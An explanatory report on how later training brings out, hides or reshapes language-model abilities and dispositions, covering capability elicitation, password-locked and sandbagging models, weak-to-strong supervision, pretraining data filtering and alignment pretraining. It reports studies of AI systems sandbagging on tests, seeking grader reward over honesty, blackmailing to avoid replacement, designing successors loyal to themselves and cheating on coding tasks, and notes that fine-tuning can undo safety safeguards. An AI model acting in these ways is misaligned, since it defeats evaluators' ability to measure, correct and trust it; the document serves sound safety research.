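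With enough data, later training can supply skills that pretraining normally provides. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) describes models that skipped pretraining and trained directly on very large sets of worked solutions. One with 14 billion weights solved 51% of a set of programming problems. A pretrained model solved 60% with the same training and at most 8.8% without it. The model that skipped pretraining started with random weights and had no ability to bring out, so the solutions must have taught it to program. The much smaller adaptations that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried on random networks had almost no such effect. The 2026 result holds for tests that closely match the training data, and it doesn't mean that a pretrained model learns as much from the same solutions.

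### A working rule

A developer can start by giving the base model a good few-shot prompt and sampling about 50 answers to each of a range of problems. If correct answers appear occasionally, a few hundred to a few thousand good examples will often make them much more common. If none are correct and the problems require facts or steps the model lacks, the model probably needs much more data, with each fact stated in several ways.

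This rule has exceptions. A model can memorise several hundred arbitrary facts from a small dataset, as it did with the medical codes, if the developer accepts slow training and checks what the model forgets. When there are too many facts or they change often, looking them up and putting them in the prompt is usually easier. Occasional success doesn't guarantee that a small dataset will be enough, because models, especially small ones, still benefit from training on hundreds of thousands of solutions to hard problems such as AIME's. 50 failures may only mean that the prompt was bad or that the model stored the fact in a form it can't use.

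## Can later training be relied on to show everything a model can do?

Overlooking a latent ability is more serious for an evaluator, who may approve a dangerous model, than for a developer, who loses some performance. Companies and government institutes test new models for abilities such as breaking into computer systems, and use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs. A test score is only a lower bound on the model's ability, because it shows what the model did with one prompt and one set of tools. Evaluators therefore try to raise the score by fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and letting it make many attempts, since users may later do the same.

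### Gains measured in pretraining compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed many such improvements: tools, prompts, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. To compare gains on different tests, they asked how much extra training computation would have had the same effect. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C, where C is the computation used to train the model and C′ is the computation an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score. If a calculator raises a model's score from 40% to 55%, and a model without one would need five times as much training computation to score 55%, the gain is 5.

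The researchers relied on published results, so they could usually give only a minimum for each gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates after fine-tuning taught it to use a search engine, a calculator and other tools. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation.

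| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of pretraining | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

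Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. Gains could be very narrow, though. InstructGPT's training was worth more than 3,900 times the computation for following instructions but gave no improvement on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They proposed that developers keep a safety buffer by applying safeguards while a model's measured abilities are still below the dangerous level, to leave room for improvements found later.

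However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tests run before a model's release often seem to overstate its practical usefulness, because they leave out much of the complexity of real work. So a careful evaluator may find nearly everything a model can do on a test and still misjudge what it could do outside the test.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

Nobody knows the full ability of an ordinary model, so an evaluator can't tell how much an elicitation method has missed. Researchers at Redwood Research and the University of Cambridge got around this by building models that perform well on a task only when the prompt contains a password (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*). They then tried to match the score with the password without using it. They used models with about 7 billion weights and four tasks: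 writing programs, solving competition mathematics, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a written solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one group of problems usually recovered performance on the others, even when each group had its own password.

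Poor examples were much less effective. When Llama-7B, a weaker model, wrote the solutions, the trained model did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below its target, however many solutions it trained on. The same problem may have affected Anthropic's test of Claude 3 for dangerous abilities, which fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their result weakens the conclusions one can draw from such a test.

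They also tried reinforcement learning, for problems where nobody can write a good solution but a program can check one. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes, provided the model's default answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the default answers were so poor that the model seldom produced a correct solution to learn from.

Greenblatt and colleagues did not test prompting, because they had not tried to make their models resist it. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Felix Hofstätter and colleagues tested it on password-locked models and on a second kind that was harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds, while activation steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability in the harder kind. They recommend fine-tuning whenever the evaluator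 has enough access to the model to do it.

The thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found suggest that an ability hidden by a short course of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with very small models in which the ability was hidden from the start of training. Unlocking it took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. The task was artificial, and an ability that is dormant for some other reason could be harder to recover.

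### A contest between hiders and testers

Sandbagging means hiding one's true ability in a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests. The blue team had to find out which ones.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three honest ones. It relied heavily on prompts, including some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Different prompts helped different models, and one of the sandbagging models improved less than some honest models did.

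In the second phase, the team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. For each test, it trained each model on one successful solution by a stronger Claude model. This recovered all the hidden performance of the model that sandbagged on many tests. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other sandbagging model underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time to set up training on tasks that use tools. Training it on other tasks did not raise its score on the exercises. After the contest, the researchers trained it on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 points.

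The password raised that model's score by only 13 points, so the extra gain needs another explanation. The team saved the model at several stages of training and kept the version with the highest test score, which inflates such gains somewhat. The example may also have brought out more ability than the password did, or taught the model something useful. Models that weren't sandbagging gained too, in one case by 10 points on GPQA. A large gain after training is therefore weak evidence that a model was sandbagging.

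The cause of a higher score matters less to someone deciding on safeguards. If one example is enough to raise a model's hacking score by 35 points, anyone who can fine-tune the model can get that score. A low excess description length during such training could similarly be a sign that the ability was within easy reach. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely fine-tune on the tested task itself, which removes sandbagging without having to detect it. But their evidence comes from a few models whose abilities were hidden on purpose, and a model that underperformed because of its own goals might resist the training.

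### Learning from a weaker supervisor

All of these methods need someone who can write or recognise a correct answer. If a model becomes better than people at some task, nobody may be able to do either. OpenAI researchers studied a version of this problem in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger base model on those partly wrong labels. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

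PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score),

where the strong ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the large one could reach 90%, and the large one trained on the small one's labels scores 75%, then PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

A student that copied its supervisor would have a PGR of 0. On 22 language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. The researchers then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term made results slightly worse when the two models were closer in size.

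The method did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, where PGR was usually about 0.1. Reward models perform this task, so Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training from human feedback will probably scale poorly to models that surpass people. The language tests may also have been too easy, because pretraining text contains many correct human answers to such questions but no answers that are beyond human ability. Future models will be very good at predicting human judgments, so they may copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors.

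### Eliciting answers with no labels at all

A model can also label the examples itself. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a search program tries out labels for a whole dataset and looks for a set with a high value of

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I.

The sum measures how well the base model can predict each label yᵢ from its example xᵢ and all the other labelled examples. The term I counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true, and α sets the balance between the two parts. For example, marking all four of the claims "7 × 8 = 56", "7 × 8 = 54", "9 × 6 = 54" and "9 × 6 = 56" as true makes each label easy to predict but creates two contradictions. Marking only the first and third as true creates none, and a model that has learned the multiplication tables can still predict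 each label from the rest.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama base models on labels from several sources and measured accuracy on new examples.

| Task | Accuracy with reference labels | With GPT-4o's labels | With the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 78.1% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a misleading question true? | 92.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
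| Did a man write the first or the second of these blog posts? | 80.5% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except in the last row, where each is one person's opinion. People scored only about 60% on the blog posts, so the model's own labels brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught it well. The only outside information used to produce the model's labels was a task description and a rule about contradictions, so this is unusually clear evidence that the base model already had this judgement, although some of the public test questions may have been in its pretraining data.

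Wen and colleagues also built a task on which they expected their method to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method finds whichever concept is most salient to the model, which may not be the one the user wants.

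*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this goes wrong, using prompts and probes on Llama base models. The methods included a substitute for the search program that needs less compute and that *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) had found to be about as accurate. When a prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, most methods' accuracy at picking the correct solution fell by more than ten points. When the researchers asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

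Rare events caused a different problem. The researchers wanted to rank malicious computer commands above safe ones, but gave the methods unlabelled examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. The best result came from a probe that the team had trained only on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, using none of these examples. With the 70-billion-weight Llama, it ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 8-billion-weight Llama, the figure was only 67%. No other method exceeded 75% with either model.

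No method was reliable across all the tests, though Canavan and colleagues did not try any that fine-tune the model. They warn that failures may go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods only when they had no correct labels to check the results against.

Anthropic has since handed part of this research to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict people's preferences between chatbot responses, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. The supervisor had 0.5 billion weights and the student 4 billion. One of the agents' best methods also did well on mathematics and programming, while another failed on programming. The team tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own data, and it gained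 half a point, which was within the noise. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and see their PGR each time. Computing PGR requires correct labels, so this feedback would be missing in the situation the research is meant to prepare for.

### When a low score limits the risk

A low score after serious elicitation can support a claim that a model is safe, but only under certain assumptions. If the worry is misuse, the testers need at least as much skill and time as the person who might misuse the model, and the same methods. A hundred full-time testers can plausibly match a lone attacker, but not everyone who may work on a model after its weights are published, which is why some developers fine-tune for the worst case before an open release. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve.

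The model might instead do worse in the test than it will in use, because it is sandbagging or for a more ordinary reason, such as imitating a human who would find the task hard. Fine-tuning on similar tasks then gives an upper bound if three things are true:

- A model that underperforms on the test also underperforms on the training tasks. The model that hid its ability only on hacking exercises broke this assumption, and training on other tasks missed it.
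- The training penalises underperformance. This requires examples or graders at least as good as the model's best work, and Llama-7B's solutions fell well short of that.
- The training succeeds in removing the underperformance. Reinforcement learning often didn't in mathematics, because the model so rarely produced a correct solution. A model could in principle cause the same failure on purpose by never trying its best strategy, though a person who suspected this could tell it which strategy to try.

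Experiments with passwords can test these assumptions only for abilities that researchers already know how to bring out. If a model had an ability that no known prompt or training could bring out, they would have no target score to compare against. The test tasks must also resemble the real danger closely enough for a low score to be informative about it.

### What evaluators do in practice

According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned by 2024 to use fine-tuning in their tests for dangerous abilities. It takes less work to prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to comply with every request, and give it suitable tools. One such model can be used for many tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) lists six versions that the company tested, including two helpful-only ones.

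Helpful-only training removes refusals, but a model that complies with a request may still do the task badly. When the blue team trained its models to stop refusing harmful requests, none improved on the tests, and most scores fell. Other researchers had succeeded with such training, but often used requests much closer to the tested tasks. Helpful-only training is therefore a reasonable way to overcome ordinary reluctance, but it works poorly when a model underperforms on only a few tasks.

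Fine-tuning on the tested task closes more of that gap, but it isn't always practical. Taylor and colleagues note that training on another model's solutions may disrupt how a reasoning model thinks, and that people may be unable to write example solutions for open-ended work such as research. The remaining option is to train on tasks with checkable answers and hope that the effect carries over.

How strongly a low score suggests that a model lacks an ability therefore depends on how evaluators trained and tested the model. With the score, they should publish whether they fine-tuned the model on the tested task, how many examples they used and who wrote them, which tools the model had, and how many attempts it could make.

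## Can choices made in pretraining survive later training?

Fine-tuning brings back many of the abilities that developers try to hide. This helps evaluators but is a problem for developers who want a safeguard to last. Developers can instead choose what text the model learns from in pretraining. Researchers have tried leaving out text that contains dangerous knowledge, and adding text in which AI systems behave well to encourage dispositions such as honesty. So far, this approach has worked better for knowledge than for dispositions.

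### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can train a finished model to refuse questions on a subject, or try to scramble its internal representation of that subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that attackers can consistently undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. They suggest a likely reason is that later training tends to hide knowledge without removing it, citing the thin wrappers that Jain and colleagues found.

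O'Brien and colleagues instead removed the relevant text before pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either a full corpus or one filtered for biology that could be relevant to weapons. They used a language model to compile a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and the strictest filter dropped any text containing at least two of them. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in midtraining. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged midtraining documents, and nearly half were cleared. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

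O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presented each option separately and compared the probabilities the model assigned to them. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading did not drop noticeably.

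The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the same 24,453 documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards had. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

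We would expect this if a filtered model has to learn each missing fact from the attacker's data, while a model with a post-training safeguard only has to recover facts it already has. But 305 million tokens is less than 0.06% of what these models trained on, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

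Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer after reading the abstract of a certain paper. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking helped here, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and the abstract together. The team also tried to go further than filtering by adding false information about the subject to the midtraining data, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

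The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones that the filter let through.

Filtering pretraining data may work better for removing facts than for removing dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues point to studies in which, after safety training, models pretrained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models pretrained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, but needs no precise knowledge to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

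### Do tuned models spring back?

One theory holds that dispositions from pretraining are hard to override because pretraining uses so much more data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a model as a compressor with limited room that has to serve several datasets at once. Suppose that it has compressed a huge pretraining corpus and a small alignment dataset, and a little new data then disturbs it. Their theorem says that its fit to each of the first two datasets worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. They write this as

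F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔD_KL(model, Dᵢ),

where |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, ΔD_KL is how much further the model's probabilities move from that dataset, and F is the same for every dataset. If the pretraining corpus is 100,000 times as large as the alignment data, the model moves 100,000 times as far from the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the weak one far more than the stiff one. They call the effect elasticity.

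The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together. In practice, developers train on them one after another, so there is no pretraining data during fine-tuning to limit how much the model changes. The proof also requires the data to follow a particular distribution, an assumption that Ji and colleagues call its main weakness. The theorem is therefore better read as an analogy for fine-tuning than as a prediction about it.

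Their experiments test the idea more directly. In one, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and had each version answer new prompts. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They take this as evidence that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it to a later one. But the margins ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and the loss also depends on how predictable each version's answers are.

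In the other experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended up lower. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) explains this in terms of the spring, with deeper alignment stretching the model further from its stable state and so strengthening the restoring force. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

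Without an effect like this, it is hard to explain why the better-trained models ended up worse. But the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the score could have fallen because the models were learning from the negative examples, and larger models may learn from them faster. Training on neutral data would separate these explanations better. Ji and colleagues also tested only small fine-tuning datasets, and say they have not checked the effect across the full course of pretraining and alignment.

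### Stories about well-behaved AI

If pretraining's effects do last through later training, a developer could use pretraining to give a model good dispositions from the start. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models the same size as O'Brien's and O'Brien's unfiltered model as the baseline. They varied only the training text about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI. For two others, they added invented news articles, research papers and stories about an AI facing a high-stakes choice, with the AI behaving well in one set and misbehaving in the other. The additions made up about 1% of the training data.

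The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option before any post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

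| Text about AI in pretraining and midtraining | Questions related to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Guessing would give 50%, so the models at 45% and 51% may have had little settled tendency. The fall to 9% is much too large to explain that way. The 6% on questions without matching documents shows that the model had not just memorised the answers.

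All four models then went through the same post-training, on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the ordinary model still chose the bad option 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples did so 9% of the time. The model that had trained on stories of misbehaving AI now also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

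The timing of the good examples made a fairly small difference. After post-training, models trained on good examples throughout pretraining chose badly 13.2% of the time. Models trained on them only in the last 1% of base training did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many added tokens. The interventions lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points. The team could do only one run of each kind, so some of that drop may be due to chance.

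The effect lasted on this test, but the post-training was a fairly weak challenge to it. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic content and misuse, not deception or power-seeking, and it included no reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The good examples also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment when the models were later trained on narrowly harmful data.

### The same documents in a larger model

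OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added the reinforcement learning that had been missing. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 of their documents about misbehaving AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

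On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and there were far fewer bad choices overall. The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. Across seven sets of chat tests, the two versions with extra documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without them. The version trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding tasks that check whether it cheats, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

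Further reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the choice of documents did. It improved every chat score except the one for blackmail, even though it rewarded correct answers to technical questions.

Both studies found that documents about AI can change how a model answers similar questions, but they differ on whether the change carries over to other behaviour. OpenAI's tests were broader and closer to real use, so its result better predicts how this particular set of documents would affect a company's product. But OpenAI added only about 340 million tokens, after pretraining had finished, and says this may have been too little or too late. Tice and colleagues didn't test this kind of chat or agent behaviour, so their models might have failed there too. A fair test would spread the good examples throughout the pretraining of a large model and then apply heavy reinforcement learning.

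### What reinforcement learning selects

Reinforcement learning can also create unintended dispositions. One is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader, the program that scores its answers, will reward and acts on that. This differs from reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding test but chooses not to because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but only because it expects the grader to reward that.

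Since such a model looks well behaved whenever the grader rewards good behaviour, researchers have to separate the two. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, do this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tune one copy on invented memos, articles and papers which state that the grader prefers a compact way of writing lists in Python while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy trains on documents that state the reverse. If R is the share of programs written in the compact style, the measure is

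Δ = logit R(grader prefers it, users don't) − logit R(users prefer it, grader doesn't),

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). With shares of 80% and 30%, Δ is about 2.2, and a positive number means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other, because a model told only about the grader might adopt its style in the belief that users want the same thing.

The team from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during the run.

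Another test made the model choose between finishing a task and keeping a promise to a supervisor to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. But both versions mentioned graders in their reasoning about equally often, in 30% to 32% of responses on related tests, so a developer who read only the reasoning could have missed the change.

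This is strong evidence that later training can alter a disposition, because the versions came from one run and shared the same pretraining. It is weaker evidence about released models, which do go through safety training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, compared Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and did not find the effect. That run differed from o3's in both model and training, so the result doesn't show which difference explains the missing effect.

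An invented example shows why a better start might only delay such a change. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1% of its attempts, and doing so earns slightly more reward, so that each round of training multiplies the odds of it by 1.1. The habit becomes the majority after 49 rounds. If better pretraining data had cut the starting share to 0.1%, it would take 73. If the habit earned no extra reward, however, training would not favour it, and the lower starting share would tend to last. Pretraining should therefore matter most when good and bad dispositions earn the same reward.

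Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures, which the team checked on several models and kinds of reinforcement learning. A simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking that starts out rarer still comes to dominate if training is varied enough, and the variety needed grows roughly as a power of its initial rarity. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the group behind the stories about well-behaved AI, stresses that behaviours which are already common have an advantage, because the model produces them more often and so earns more reward for them. We can't tell from either of these simple models how large the effects are in a leading company's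 training run.

Developers can also choose what to reward. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness during reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on a range of other alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on an open model with 20 billion weights, using only 100 training steps. The trained model also behaved better when prompts pushed it to play a hostile character. Results on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute partly to the quality of their data and partly to newer models having less room to improve.

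## Who controls a model's behaviour when adaptation is cheap?

If later training can outweigh earlier choices, whoever does it has a lot of influence over the model, and that may not be the company that first trained it. The pretrainer trains the base model, an adapter trains or edits it further, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user types the requests. OpenAI is the pretrainer, adapter and deployer for ChatGPT, whereas Alibaba pretrained the small Qwen model that Astra edited. Outsiders could change that model's weights because Alibaba had published them.

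### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What an outsider can change | What the original developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The wording of requests, and saved preferences | Weights, standing instructions, monitoring, the account |
| Programming interface | Standing instructions, examples, tools, number of answers sampled | Weights, usage rules, monitoring, the account |
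| Fine-tuning service | Weights, indirectly, by supplying training data | Which data and methods to allow, and the tuned copy itself |
| Open weights | Everything after pretraining | The terms of the licence |

Prompts alone can change a model's behaviour a good deal, as the URIAL prompt did for base models. But companies that sell access to a closed model normally offer only the post-trained version, so customers can't start from the base model and adapt it differently.

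A fine-tuning service lets customers change a model's weights without downloading them. The company trains a private copy on its own computers, and it can reject the customer's data, test the result or shut the copy down. If the weights are open, anyone with suitable hardware can retrain, steer or edit the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

Cheap adaptation gives control over a model's behaviour only to those with access to capable pretrained weights. A team with a few hundred dollars for fine-tuning can't adapt a model if its owner sells only chat access, and the team probably can't afford to pretrain a substitute. The control is also imprecise, because fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change behaviour far outside the dataset's subject.

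### An investment firm's judgement

The hedge fund Bridgewater wanted a model that could pick out the documents its investors should read. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, published in June 2026, describes six such tasks. One is to identify central bank documents that signal the direction of interest rates, and another is to identify news articles that matter to a senior investor. Bridgewater's investors considered an article about President Trump's threat of new tariffs on China relevant, but not one about his claim to Greenland.

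Versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini were right about half the time when the prompt only stated the task. With instructions written by Bridgewater's experts, their accuracy rose to around 75%, and the best of them reached 78.2%. The experts found it hard to put the rest of their judgement into words, so the firm turned to fine-tuning.

Expert time was scarce, so Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, but many were wrong. The team trained a model on these labels, ran it on the same documents, and sent the experts only the cases where the model's label differed from the non-expert's. A difference suggested that the non-expert's label was wrong or the case was hard. This check would have missed mistakes that the model had learned to repeat, but the team measured the final accuracy on separate documents.

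The team then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, as PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street’s Own Data Just Beat GPT* notes. This raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 84.7%. The trained model made about 30% fewer mistakes than the best closed model and cost 13.8 times less to run. As with the invented parking rule, pretraining can't have taught Qwen this firm's preferences, but it probably supplied most of what the model needed to apply them.

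The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out that these figures come from the two companies' own evaluation. Thinking Machines also sells the training service that Bridgewater used. The evaluation compared a fine-tuned model with models that were only prompted, so a fine-tuned GPT or Claude might have done better still. The companies did not publish the number of labels, so we can't tell from this case how few would have been enough.

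Bridgewater's control depended on its ownership of the corrected labels and on Alibaba's release of a capable open model. Without such a model, Bridgewater would have had to rely on prompts or give its labels to a fine-tuning service run by the owner of a closed model.

### What the original developer keeps

Alibaba still chose the text that its Qwen models learned from, and people who adapt the models can't easily reverse that choice. For example, knowledge that a developer filters out of pretraining takes much more work to restore than knowledge that later training has only hidden. The developer also decides whether to publish its next model.

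A developer that keeps its weights private has far more control, because it can write rules, train the model to follow them, watch how people use it and cut off those who break its terms. OpenAI calls its published rules the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised them on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

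According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It may take one side if a user or developer explicitly asks, but not just because the user seems likely to prefer that side. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that the model can adapt to people's preferences.

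OpenAI's published Model Spec is a statement of intent, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Outsiders can use this gap to hold the company to account, but they have no vote on the rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it does not want control of AI "concentrated in the hands of a few", yet it alone sets and changes the boundaries. A customer who objects can complain or leave, but leaving is practical only if another company offers a comparable model. Customers may also have to rebuild a product when OpenAI retires the model it uses.

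### Training on a rival's answers

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can train their own models on its answers. Training on a few thousand answers mostly transfers style, but training on hundreds of thousands of worked solutions can transfer a good deal of reasoning skill. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using their models to develop competing ones. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

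The companies that object to this argue that a rival gets the results of expensive research for the price of the queries, and that the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Their critics reply that these companies trained their own models on other people's writing, often without permission, and that a rule against building competitors is a way for a few firms to protect their position. Both sides have a point. A ban on fake accounts is easy to defend, but a ban on all competing uses would also apply to a customer who paid for every answer and wanted to train its own small model.

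Companies have less legal power to stop others from training on their models' answers than their terms of service suggest. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a company may have no copyright in its model's raw answers and has to rely on its contract with the customer. That contract may not bind someone who downloads answers that a customer has posted online. Copying is also hard to prove, because the web now contains so much chatbot text that a new model can resemble ChatGPT even if its developer never queried ChatGPT. DeepSeek's licence for R1, by contrast, expressly allows others to train on the model's outputs.

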